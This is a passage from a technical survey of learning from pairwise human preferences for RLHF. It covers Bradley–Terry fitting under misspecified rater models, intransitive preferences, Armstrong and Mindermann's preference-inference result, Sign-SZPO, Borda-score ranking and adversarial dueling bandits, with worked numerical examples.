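Treating dependent answers as independent makes a test overconfident. Suppose the 420 answers per pair came from 42 people who each judged the pair ten times and always answered the same way. Toyoda's formula would count 420 independent answers when there are only 42. The standard error of a win rate near 50% would be about 7.7 percentage points instead of 2.4, so a 55% win rate would be very weak evidence of a preference.

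A developer can test whether the probabilities stay fixed by comparing early answers with late ones. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of whether two sets of comparisons have the same preference probabilities, without assuming any scores or order. The test detected no change in the relative strength of teams in four European football leagues from one season to the next, but it did detect a difference between direct comparisons and comparisons that the researchers derived from numerical ratings.

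This test also needs at least two answers per pair from each group. Rastogi and colleagues prove that with one answer per pair, no test can work without further assumptions. Suppose both groups flip a fair coin on every pair. Their preference probabilities are identical, and their answers match on about half the pairs. Now suppose each group has a firm but arbitrary view on every pair, unrelated to the other group's. Their preference probabilities are opposite on about half the pairs, but their answers still match on about half.

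People who are still finding out what they like systematically break the fixed-probability assumption. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone exploring film genres before settling on thrillers. They assume only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then work out the person's favourite by guessing whatever the person chose last. Over time, the loss from these guesses is at most slightly more than the loss from the person's own mistakes.

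The observer can't do much better than that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that for any method of estimating how much the person values each option, there is a learner for whom the method's total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The values can be estimated if the person follows the logistic rule with beliefs that converge to the truth, but that assumes a model of the rater.

### Inconsistent raters with consistent totals

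Even if every assumption holds and the pooled answers pass, individual raters may be inconsistent. Suppose half the raters have circular preferences, with X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and the other half have the reverse. Each pair then splits 50–50, so the Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled answers perfectly by giving X, Y and Z equal scores. Conversely, raters who are each consistent can produce circular majority preferences.

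Caliari and Petri (2024) study when a group of irrational people can produce the same overall choice frequencies as a group of rational people in *Irrational Random Utility Models*. They call people rational if they have a fixed ranking and always choose the highest-ranked option available. In their example, diners choose from menus of chicken, steak and frogs' legs.

| Menu | Ann | Ben | Cem | Dee |
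|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, steak, frogs' legs | chicken | steak | steak | chicken |
| Chicken, steak | chicken | steak | chicken | steak |
| Chicken, frogs' legs | chicken | chicken | chicken | chicken |
| Steak, frogs' legs | steak | steak | steak | steak |

Suppose Ann and Ben each follow a fixed ranking, but one ranks chicken above steak and the other ranks steak above chicken. Cem switches from chicken to steak when frogs' legs join the menu, although Cem never orders them, and Dee switches from steak to chicken. A population split evenly between Anns and Bens makes the same total choices from every menu as one split evenly between Cems and Dees. An analyst who sees only the totals can't tell whether everyone is rational or nobody is.

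Everyone in this example could be irrational because the split is exactly 50–50. If 51% choose chicken and 49% choose steak, both from the full menu and from the menu of two, some people must be rational. An irrational diner who picks chicken from the full menu has to pick steak from the menu of two, and only 49% do that. So at least 2% must choose chicken both times. But the other 98% could all be irrational, like Cem and Dee.

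Caliari and Petri prove that a population of rational people can be replaced by one with no rational members, without changing the totals of their choices, only if the rational people's preferences are sufficiently uncorrelated. They also prove a weaker result that covers far more cases. If every option has some chance of being picked, as in the Bradley–Terry model's extension to larger sets, the totals are compatible with some share of irrational people, though that share may be small. The basic idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who showed in 1962 that erratic shoppers can together produce orderly demand.

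A developer who asks the same person about all three pairs in a triple can see that person's cycles, so this problem comes partly from pooling different people's answers. But the developer would still have to work out how those choices relate to the person's preferences.

### Separating preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation, so no further data could help. They split the explanation of the person's behaviour into a reward function, which gives the value of each action to the person, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

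Armstrong and Mindermann then show that any reward function at all can explain the behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. They build three extreme explanations that always work:

- **A fully rational agent.** Its reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and its planner always picks the action with the highest reward.
- **Its exact opposite.** Its reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and its planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.
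- **An indifferent agent.** It values nothing, and its planner produces the person's behaviour whatever the rewards are.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, too, raters' answers cannot show whether the raters are rational. Suppose response i scores 1, response j scores 0 and the rationality parameter β is 1. Raters then pick i 73% of the time. If i instead scores −1 and β is −1, the product of β and the score gap is unchanged, so raters still pick i 73% of the time. Reversing the signs of β and all the scores leaves the predictions unchanged for every pair in every data set. The answers therefore fit people who tend to pick the response they like less as well as they fit people who tend to pick the one they prefer.

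This reversal turns the ranking upside down, whereas adding the same number to every score is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing result to show that, no matter how an AI system acts, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They show that the three extreme explanations are among the simplest, because a program that already describes the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of them. Reversing a sensible explanation only flips two signs, so the reversed version is also about as simple as the original.

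A sensible explanation has to contain much more. In one experiment, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human preferences would have to include the size of each such bias in different situations. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is less secure than the rest of the argument, since Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture and support it mostly with examples, such as people from different cultures disagreeing about what counts as rational. The proofs also depend on the choice of programming language, and they exclude languages designed to favour a particular answer.

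Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observations alone cannot rule out that raters always pick what they dislike. No developer seriously believes this, and ruling it out is easy, but the observer has to do so by adding what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions whenever they judge that a friend made a mistake, and because people often agree with one another, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share many of these assumptions. In the two researchers' view, assuming random errors around a true preference is too strong, because real errors are systematic, and assuming only simplicity is too weak. They hope that a few modest assumptions in between would be enough.

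The less extreme cases are the hard ones for a developer. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally informative answers 60% of the time. They may value length, which would give the longer answer a score about 0.4 higher. Or they may value the two answers equally, but length sways their judgment by the same amount. Both explanations predict 60% for every future comparison of this kind, so neither more raters nor more repeats can show which is right. Yet the developer should train for longer answers if the first is right and correct for length if the second is.

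The developer could ask the raters to choose again after reading both answers slowly. If the preference for length disappears, that suggests a bias only if one assumes that careful choices are closer to people's values than quick ones. Asking the raters which of their choices were mistakes has the same problem, because their replies are also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. The Bradley–Terry model also makes a normative assumption. Because β is positive, it treats whatever raters pick more often, including length, as what they value more.

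## What is learned when the assumed rater model is wrong

Fitting a reward model produces scores whether or not the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters, because even circular preferences have best-fitting scores. A developer who can't confirm that Bradley–Terry holds therefore needs to know what the scores mean when it doesn't. Some learners never use a link function but still assume something about the raters.

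### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues prove that standard fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the raters' actual preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. Suppose raters pick i over j with probability p, and the model predicts q. The average penalty for that pair is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Some of this penalty would remain even if the model predicted p exactly, because the raters themselves vary. That part doesn't depend on the scores. What is left is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly q predicts events that happen at rate p. Over all pairs,

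$$\text{average penalty} = \text{constant} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} w \left[\, p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \,\right]$$

where w is the pair's share of all comparisons. The bracket is zero only when q equals p. If some scores meet the ratio condition from the previous section, fitting makes every bracket zero for the pairs that raters compared. Otherwise it settles on the scores with the smallest weighted sum.

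In the X, Y, Z example, suppose raters judge each pair 100 times. X beats Y 90 times, Y beats Z 60 times and Z beats X 60 times. The best fit gives X a score of 0.42, Z a score of 0 and Y a score of −0.42, so the order is X, Z, Y. The model then underestimates each of these win rates by about 20 points. It predicts that X beats Y about 70% of the time, and that Y beats Z and Z beats X only about 40% of the time, so it predicts the wrong favourite in the last two pairs.

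The order X, Z, Y agrees with only one of the three majorities. X, Y, Z would agree with two of them, and with 190 of the 300 individual picks instead of 170. Fitting still gives X, Z, Y because the KL divergence grows quickly for lopsided pairs. Predicting 50% adds 0.37 to the sum when the true figure is 90%, but only 0.02 when it is 60%, so the X–Y pair dominates.

With the logistic curve, the best fit always makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted ranking is therefore the ranking by total wins, which is also the ranking by Borda score. Here X won 130 of its 200 comparisons, Z won 100 and Y won 70, so the fitted order is X, Z, Y.

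More data doesn't remove the error caused by a wrong rater model. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 16 artificial items and two sets of simulated preferences. One set followed the Bradley–Terry model. They altered the other so that no scores could reproduce it, but kept its closest Bradley–Terry model the same. They then trained small neural networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. At the largest size, the learned scores were about equally close to the target for both sets. The predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. The second error was still falling slowly, so it may fall a little further with more data, but it can't reach zero.

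### How the choice of questions changes the ranking

When the Bradley–Terry model holds, any set of comparisons that links all the responses leads to the same scores in the long run, and the weights affect only how fast the learner reaches them. When the model fails, the weights also affect the scores themselves. The table shows the best fit to X, Y and Z for different numbers of comparisons, with the raters' preferences the same in every row.

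| Comparisons of X–Y, Y–Z, Z–X | Fitted order | Predicted: X beats Y (true 90%) | Predicted: Y beats Z (true 60%) | Predicted: Z beats X (true 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | X, Z, Y | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| 25, 100, 100 | three-way tie | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 100, 100 | Y, Z, X | 31% | 60% | 60% |
| 100, 0, 100 | Z, X, Y | 90% | 7% | 60% |
| 100, 100, 0 | X, Y, Z | 90% | 60% | 7% |

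Any of the three responses can come first, depending on how often raters compare each pair. If they never compare X with Y, the order becomes Y, Z, X, and the model predicts that Y beats X 69% of the time, when Y really wins 10%. The error doesn't show up in the fit, because the two remaining pairs form a chain and scores can match a chain exactly. Y also comes first and X last if raters compare X with Y fewer than 25 times for every 100 comparisons of each other pair.

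This can happen without anyone rigging the questions. A developer might sensibly stop asking about a pair once the answer is clear and spend the money on close calls. Here the clear pair is X–Y, since raters prefer X nine times out of ten, so asking about it less would favour Y.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) reports the same dependence for Elo, the rating system from chess. After each game, Elo moves both players' scores in proportion to the gap between the result and a logistic prediction. Even when results are circular, the long-run scores can have a unique solution, but it depends on who plays whom.

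When a reward model is trained for a language model, the weighting also applies across prompts. A single network scores the answers to every prompt and can't represent every pattern of scores. If it can't fit both coding and medical questions well, the kind with more comparisons has more influence on the scores.

Pukdee and colleagues looked at how the choice of comparisons matters with real data. They trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested all four versions on pairs from one of them, UltraFeedback. The version trained on UltraFeedback agreed with the test labels 82% of the time, compared with 78% for SHP, 75% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74% for HH-RLHF. The last two data sets concentrate on safety. Part of the explanation is connectivity, their measure of how well the training comparisons determine the score differences in the test pairs.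 It was much lower for the two safety data sets than for SHP. This is weaker evidence than the X, Y, Z example, because the data sets differ in many other ways and a reward model supplied the test labels.

Because a wrong model makes the scores depend on which questions raters are asked, a developer can check the model by fitting the scores twice, on two different sets of pairs that each link all the responses. If the model holds and there are enough comparisons, the two fits should give roughly the same scores. A large, stable difference means that the model is wrong. This check can't work with one pair per prompt, for the reasons in the previous section.

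### Two ways to fit the same wrong model

The method of fitting can also change the ranking. Makur and Singh compute Bradley–Terry scores from a random walk. At each step, the walker picks another option at random and moves there with a probability proportional to how often that option beats the current one. An option's score is the long-run share of time the walker spends there. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, these shares are proportional to the true scores h(i). For X, Y and Z the shares are about 45%, 20% and 35%, which gives the same order as the standard fit with equal comparisons.

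The two methods can disagree because the walker spends more time at strong options, so a win against a strong option counts for more than a win against a weak one. A ranking by average wins counts all wins equally. In the reversal mentioned in the previous section, option 1 has more expected wins than option 2 but gets a lower score from the walk. A departure of order 1/√K is enough to cause this, so the more options there are, the smaller the departure that can reverse a ranking. Ignoring a constant factor, that departure is about 0.1 for 100 options and 0.01 for 10,000.

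Makur and Singh show that this reversal can happen but don't estimate how often it does. The two options are also close, since option 1's lead in total wins stays fixed as K grows and its lead in average win rate shrinks towards zero. The standard fit would not make this reversal, because with equal numbers of comparisons it always ranks by wins. Two accepted ways of fitting the same model can therefore rank the same options in opposite orders when the model is slightly wrong.

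Average wins are an unreliable check on the Bradley–Terry model when some pairs are missing. Makur and Singh note that the ranking by average wins can then differ from the Bradley–Terry ranking even if the model is exactly right. For example, an option will have a high win rate if it happened to face weak opponents.

### Learning from the majority alone

A learner can avoid choosing a link function if it uses each comparison only to infer which option is better, not by how much. Under the logistic curve, a 90% majority implies a gap of 2.2 between two scores and a 60% majority implies a gap of 0.4, so the first gap is 5.4 times as large. Under a straight-line link function, it is only 4 times as large. The majority's choice is the better option under both, because any increasing link function that equals 50% when the scores are equal gives the better option the majority.

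Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, build a learning algorithm on this fact. It trains a policy, meaning a network that chooses actions. For a simulated robot the actions are movements, and for a language model they are words. A run is one complete attempt at the task. The policy has d adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its value is the average reward of its runs. Each of the T updates has five steps:

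1. **Perturb the policy.** The learner draws a random direction, one random number per parameter, and moves the parameters a small distance μ in that direction. This gives a second, slightly different policy.
2. **Produce runs.** Each policy produces n batches of B runs.
3. **Collect comparisons.** A rater sees one batch from each policy and says which is better on average. This happens n times.
4. **Take the majority.** The learner counts which policy won more often. It ignores the size of the majority and keeps only the sign: +1 if the perturbed policy won and −1 if it lost.
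5. **Update.** The learner moves the current policy along the random direction if the sign is +1 and the opposite way if it is −1.

If the perturbation is small, value changes almost linearly over that distance, so the sign shows whether the direction increases value. A random direction is mostly perpendicular to the gradient, but over many updates the perpendicular parts cancel, and what remains points along the gradient. The procedure resembles dueling bandit gradient descent, an older method that also moves towards a perturbation that wins.

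The cancelling is slow. With 6,000 parameters, roughly the number in Zhang and Ying's robot experiments, a random direction has a length of about 77. Even if every majority is right, the uphill part of the step averages only 0.8, about 1% of its length. The comparisons also don't measure the size of an improvement, so the learner takes steps of the same size for large and small ones. But wrong majorities are most likely when the direction is almost exactly sideways, and those mistakes do the least harm.

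The same researchers' earlier algorithm, ZPG, from *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2025), perturbs the policy in much the same way but requires a known link function. It shows each pair of runs to several raters, estimates the share who prefer one run, and uses the link function to convert that share into a difference in value. The step size depends on that difference. If the link function is wrong, the steps are the wrong size but still tend to go in the right direction.

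### How fast it learns

The guarantee concerns the slope of the landscape at the policy that the learner returns, which it picks at random from those it visited. A slope of zero means that no small change would improve the policy to first order. Zhang and Ying prove that, with well-chosen step sizes, the expected slope is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}\; n^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_B}\right)$$

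leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. H is the length of a run, and s is the steepness of the link function where the two values are equal, which is 1/4 for the standard logistic curve.

The first term comes from learning by random perturbations and would exist even if the raters never made a mistake. Halving it takes four times as many updates. The second term comes from using a limited number of votes to find the majority, and halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons per update. Halving both therefore takes 64 times as many comparisons in total. Raters who are better at telling similar runs apart have a larger s, which reduces the second term. A developer can get the same effect by asking several raters about each pair and using their majority, if their errors are independent.

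The third term concerns nearly tied policies. Zhang and Ying define ε(B) as the gap in value above which the raters' average answer reliably favours the better policy when each batch contains B runs. Near a peak in value, a small perturbation changes the value by less than this, so the majority may favour either policy and the learner can't get any closer to the peak. A smaller perturbation makes the ties worse, and a larger one takes the learner beyond the region where the value is almost flat. The best perturbation size depends on ε(B) and the link function, which the developer doesn't know. Zhang and Ying suggest a substitute based on upper bounds.

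Near ties are a problem even if the raters never make a mistake, as one of the paper's examples shows. Policy 0 always earns a reward of 1. Policy 1 earns 2 with a small probability ε. Otherwise it earns 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8, for an average of 1. Policy 1 is therefore better by ε on average. A rater who always picks the run with the larger reward will prefer Policy 1's run with probability 0.2 + 0.8ε. If ε is 0.1, Policy 1 wins only 28% of the comparisons, and more comparisons make the learner more certain of the wrong answer. Policy 1 wins a majority only when ε is above 0.375.

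That threshold falls to 0.277 for raters who follow the logistic curve and disappears for raters with a linear link function. With a linear link, the chance that a rater picks an option rises in proportion to its reward advantage, so rare large wins count in full. The perfect rater is worse here because they give the same answer whether an option wins by 4 or by a tiny margin.

Larger batches also help. Zhang and Ying show that ε(B) is at most of order H/√B, because the average of a large batch is close to the policy's true value. By this bound, halving the third term takes batches 16 times as large. The rater would have to judge the average quality of a whole batch, and Zhang and Ying accept that people may not do this accurately.

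### Experiments with the wrong link function

Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Simulated raters chose between runs using either the logistic curve or a straight line as the link function, and the methods that need a link function always assumed the logistic curve. The table gives the average reward of the final policy over 50 repetitions. Online DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons, using a formula derived from the Bradley–Terry model. The evolution strategy keeps whichever of two policies the raters prefer. The last row is the standard method, which trains a reward model first.

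| Method | Assumes a link function | HalfCheetah, logistic raters | HalfCheetah, straight-line raters | Hopper, logistic raters | Hopper, straight-line raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | Yes | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | No | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Online DPO | Yes | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | No | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

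ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when its link function was right. When the link function was wrong, ZPG's reward fell by 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by 3% and 2%. This fits the theory, since both methods find the right direction and only ZPG's step sizes depend on the link function.

We learn less about link functions from the other rows. The reward-model method did very badly even with the right curve, so the mismatch can't explain its results. The evolution strategy uses no link function, but its reward on Hopper still fell by 22% with straight-line raters. Some of the drops may therefore come from the new raters giving less useful answers rather than from a wrong assumption about them.

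The experiments also differ from the setting of the proof. The learner compared only one pair of single runs per update and passed its directions to AdamW, a standard optimizer that smooths recent steps. Zhang and Ying say single runs were enough because the robots' movements are nearly deterministic and the rewards are regular. Each comparison went to 101 simulated raters. If each rater independently has a 55% chance of picking the better run, the majority is right about 84% of the time. The 1,000 updates used 101,000 judgments to train a network with about 6,000 parameters.

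Zhang and Ying also tested Sign-SZPO in a grid world, where an agent collects rewards on a five-by-five board and random disturbances sometimes change its moves. The learner used 1,000 runs between updates. With straight-line raters, Sign-SZPO and ZPG reached similar rewards, but ZPG took longer. They haven't yet tested the algorithm with human raters or on language models.

### What the majority still has to get right

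Sign-SZPO does not assume a formula for the link function, but it still assumes that every run has a true value. The proof requires a single, fixed, smooth link function that always increases and is symmetric, so that swapping the two options swaps the probabilities. Values must also vary smoothly across policies, and the proof guarantees only a locally good policy, so a much better one may exist elsewhere.

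A cycle breaks the first assumption, because no values can fit it under any increasing link function. A learner that always moves to the response the majority prefers would go from X to Z to Y and back to X, and would never settle. Bradley–Terry fitting does settle, but if each pair is compared equally often, it settles on X, although 60% of raters prefer Z to X.

Some researchers respond to cycles by no longer assuming a true value and instead looking for the policy that raters prefer to any other. Zhang and Ying object that this policy can be far from the one with the highest reward. In their example, raters choose Policy 0 over Policy 1 in 72% of comparisons when ε is 0.1, even though Policy 1 earns more on average. Choosing Policy 0 is a mistake only if the developer cares more about the average reward than about how often raters are satisfied. Someone using a medical chatbot might reasonably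 prefer an adequate answer every time to an excellent one every fifth time.

A small bias that most raters share can mislead Sign-SZPO, because it mostly compares policies that are almost identical, and there a small lean can decide the majority. If raters slightly favour longer answers that are no better, the perturbation that makes answers a little longer will tend to win at each update, and the learner will move towards longer answers. More raters with the same lean would not help. Sign-SZPO is less sensitive when the majority is clear. A lean that turns a 70% majority into 65% would not change its step, but would reduce the score gap from Bradley–Terry fitting from 0.85 to 0.62.

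## Counting wins instead of modelling raters

A learner that follows the majority can cycle between options, as the previous section showed, but it can settle if it instead looks for the option with the best average record against all the others. It can find that option by counting wins, without a link function or true values.

### The Borda score and its critics

The Borda score of option i, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, is its average preference probability against the other options:

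$$b(i) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p(i,j)$$

This is the chance that i beats an opponent drawn at random. In the example from the first section, X beats Y 90% of the time and Z 40% of the time, so X scores 0.65. Z scores 0.50 and Y scores 0.35. X is the Borda winner, although 60% of raters prefer Z when they see only X and Z. X leads because it beats Y far more often than Z does, so Z wins if the developer drops Y from the pool.

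When a rater model holds, the choice of goal makes no difference. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* that under the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model, the Borda order is the same as the order of the model's scores. Under weaker assumptions, the Condorcet winner can have a lower Borda score than another answer. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A-B-C and the other 40% rank them B-C-A. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats each rival 60% of the time, which gives it a Borda score of 0.60. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its Borda score is 0.70.

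*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda scoring and argues that RLHF inherits it. The argument rests on a result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that standard preference learning combines raters' views by Borda count when raters differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't capture. In this example, a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons for each pair would score B above A because of C, although 60% of raters put A first and nobody prefers C to B. Without C, A wins 60 to 40, so a developer can change the winner by adding weak answers to the pool.

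B's supporters could reply that 40% of raters put A last and nobody puts B last. Choosing between the majority's favourite and the answer that everyone finds acceptable is a value judgement, and counting wins settles it implicitly. Gajane (2024), in *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits*, gives more practical reasons for using the Borda winner. It always exists, whereas MSLR-WEB10k, a widely used web search data set, has no Condorcet winner. It is also less sensitive to errors in the estimates. If A beat B only 51% of the time, an error of two points would mean A no longer appeared to be the Condorcet winner, but would move the Borda scores of A and B by only one point each. *Learning from Human Feedback*, a dissertation from UCLA, also studies the main alternative for circular preferences, the von Neumann winner, which is a mixture of options that no single option beats.

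### Finding the best record

The simplest method is to compare randomly chosen pairs and rank the options by wins. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses this method and treats it as a special case of Borda's. It wastes comparisons on options that are clearly out of the running. Heckel and colleagues let the learner choose its questions as it goes. To find the best k options, their algorithm repeats these steps:

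1. **Compare.** Every undecided option faces an opponent drawn at random from all the other options, including those the learner has already decided on.
2. **Count.** The learner updates each undecided option's win rate, which estimates its Borda score.
3. **Set the margin.** After t rounds, the margin of error is $\sqrt{\log(125K\log(1.12t)/\delta)/t}$, where δ is the chance of a wrong answer that the developer accepts.
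4. **Decide.** An option joins the top group if its win rate is more than four margins above that of the first option outside the group. It joins the rest if its win rate is more than four margins below that of the last option inside.

The learner stops when no option is undecided. Because the opponent is chosen at random, each comparison works like a toss of a coin whose chance of heads is the option's Borda score, so the learner never has to estimate a preference probability for any pair.

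If we number the options from best to worst, the comparisons needed are of order

$$\sum_{i \le k} \frac{1}{(b_i - b_{k+1})^2} + \sum_{i > k} \frac{1}{(b_k - b_i)^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Halving a gap quadruples the cost of the options it separates. Suppose a developer wants the best of ten options whose scores are 0.05 apart. The sum is about 1,000, while the corresponding figure for comparing random pairs is 4,000. With 100 options whose scores are 0.005 apart, the figures are about 105,000 and 4 million. The saving disappears if all the losing options are tied, because then none of them drops out early. Heckel and colleagues looked at two online surveys in which people chose between pairs of proposals, one on the environment in New York City and one on education. The scores were spread widely enough for the active method to need far fewer answers.

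The missing constants are large. For X, Y and Z, the sum for finding the best option is only 100, but with a 5% chance of error and win rates that match the true scores, the algorithm would need about 17,800 comparisons. It would drop Y after about 1,950 rounds and separate X from Z after about 7,900. Heckel and colleagues consider their margins too cautious. In a simulation with five options, much narrower margins still kept errors below the chosen level. Those margins would cut the total for X, Y and Z to about 480, but the proof doesn't cover them.

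### How little the Bradley–Terry model saves

Heckel and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. Take an option that misses the top group by a gap Δ, and raise its chance of winning against every opponent by Δ. The correct answer changes, so a reliable method must compare that option often enough to tell the two situations apart. This takes at least

$$\frac{\log(1/2\delta)}{16\,\Delta^2}$$

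comparisons on average. Adding this up over all the options gives the same sum of squared gaps as before. The proof requires every preference probability to lie between 37.5% and 62.5%.

They also show that a method that knows the link function, and works only when that function is right, could save at most a logarithmic factor in comparisons. It still needs at least c × log(1/2δ) times the same sum, where c depends on how lopsided the comparisons are. For the Bradley–Terry model, c is 0.164 if all preference probabilities lie between 37.5% and 62.5%, and 0.07 if they lie between 25% and 75%. Bradley–Terry problems aren't inherently easier either, because any Borda scores that raters can produce with preference probabilities in such a range can also come from a Bradley–Terry pool within the same range.

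The condition on the probabilities matters because the lower bound weakens quickly as they become more extreme. By the same formula, c falls to about 0.006 when probabilities range from 10% to 90%, and below 0.00001 when they range from 1% to 99%, so the bound is almost uninformative for very lopsided comparisons. A model of the raters' errors can help with those. If raters always pick the better option, finding the best one is a sorting problem that takes on the order of K log K comparisons, against K² log K for counting wins, or roughly 460 against 46,000 for 100 options. Two answers sampled from the same language model are usually more evenly matched, so the result applies to them.

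In simulations with ten options that followed the Bradley–Terry model, counting wins needed no more comparisons than two algorithms that rely on such structure, except when some preference probabilities were close to 1. Heckel and colleagues then replaced a fraction of the preference probabilities with random numbers. Counting wins stayed accurate, while the other two algorithms often failed even after small changes. The researchers note that the other algorithms were not built for such data. Those algorithms were also judged on whether they found the Borda winner, which only the counting method was designed to find.

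### Preferences that change every round

Counting wins still assumes that each pair's preference probability never changes. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, drop this assumption. An adversary writes down a complete set of preference probabilities for every round before the learning starts. The benchmark i* is the option with the highest total Borda score over all T rounds, and the regret for showing i and j in round t is

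$$b_t(i^*) - \tfrac12\big(b_t(i) + b_t(j)\big)$$

If every round has the preferences given for X, Y and Z, showing X against itself has zero regret and showing Z against itself has a regret of 0.15 per round. No choice has negative regret, whereas some did under the measure in the first section.

Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, adapts a standard bandit method that shifts probability towards options with good records. In each round:

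1. The learner draws two options independently from its current probabilities q. It may draw the same one twice.
2. A rater picks one.
3. If the first option i beat the second option j, the learner credits i with 1/(K q(i) q(j)). Every other option gets zero.
4. The learner multiplies each option's weight by e raised to η times its credit, where η is a small step size, and converts the weights into probabilities. It then mixes in a fraction γ of completely random draws.

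Dividing by q(i) and q(j) corrects for how often the learner shows each option, so the expected credit equals the option's average win rate, with an option's comparison against itself counted as 50%. The correction also makes the credits noisy. If the learner shows X with probability 0.8 and Y and Z with probability 0.1 each, X gets a credit of about 4 for beating Y, but Y gets about 33 for beating Z. The random draws limit the size of the credits by keeping every probability at γ/K or more.

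The regret has three sources, which add up to at most

$$\gamma T + \frac{\eta K T}{\gamma} + \frac{\log K}{\eta}$$

before a final factor of at most 2. The first term is the cost of the random draws, the second comes from the noise, and the third is the cost of starting with no information. Fewer random draws mean more noise. The best balance gives a regret of at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3). For ten options and a million rounds, the learner makes about 2.8% of its draws at random.

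In an ordinary bandit problem, where the learner sees the payoff of the option it chose, the noise term is only ηKT and the regret can be of order √(KT). The table compares the rates for ten options.

| Rounds | √(KT), with payoffs | K^(1/3)T^(2/3), with comparisons | Proven limit for Dueling-EXP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 316 | 1,000 | 7,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,200 | 21,500 | 171,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 31,600 | 464,000 | 3,680,000 |

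Regret can never exceed 1 per round, so the proven limit on regret is almost uninformative at 10,000 rounds. With 100 options, it is uninformative until about 100,000 rounds. A modified version has a similar limit that holds with high probability, not only on average.

### Why the learner must show poor options

Saha and colleagues prove that every learner has regret of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3) on some problem, so Dueling-EXP3 is close to the best possible. Their hard case has two equal groups of options, good and bad. Options within a group are evenly matched. Good options beat bad ones with probability 0.9, except for one slightly better option that beats them with probability 0.9 + ε.

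Comparing two good options doesn't help the learner find the special one, because it ties with the other good ones. The learner can identify it only by comparing good options with bad ones, which takes on the order of K/ε² rounds and loses about 0.2 in each. Without these comparisons, it loses on the order of ε in every round. When ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), which is 0.02 for K = 10 options and T = 1,000,000 rounds, both strategies lose on the order of K^(1/3)T^(2/3) in total.

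The preferences in this example never change, so the T^(2/3) rate comes from aiming for the Borda winner. Letting an adversary change the preferences every round increases the rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

The example also limits what Heckel and colleagues' result means for a developer. Under any strictly increasing link function, two options that tie have equal scores and must do equally well against every other option, so this case can't arise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the learner could find the special option by comparing good options with each other, which adds little regret. Assuming a rater model saves few comparisons, but can greatly reduce regret. A company that pays for judgements in batches therefore needs few extra comparisons if it counts wins, but a chatbot that tests answers on live users may incur much more regret. Saha and colleagues left open whether a learner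 that sees only who won could reach √(KT) regret when the options' true values change every round.

### Easier and harder versions

Regret is much lower if one option is consistently ahead. In the fixed-gap version, the preferences may still change, but one option's average Borda score so far always leads every other option's by at least Δ. The learner compares random pairs until one option's lead is statistically clear, then shows that option against itself for the remaining rounds. Saha and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most

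$$\frac{64K}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{2KT}{\delta}$$

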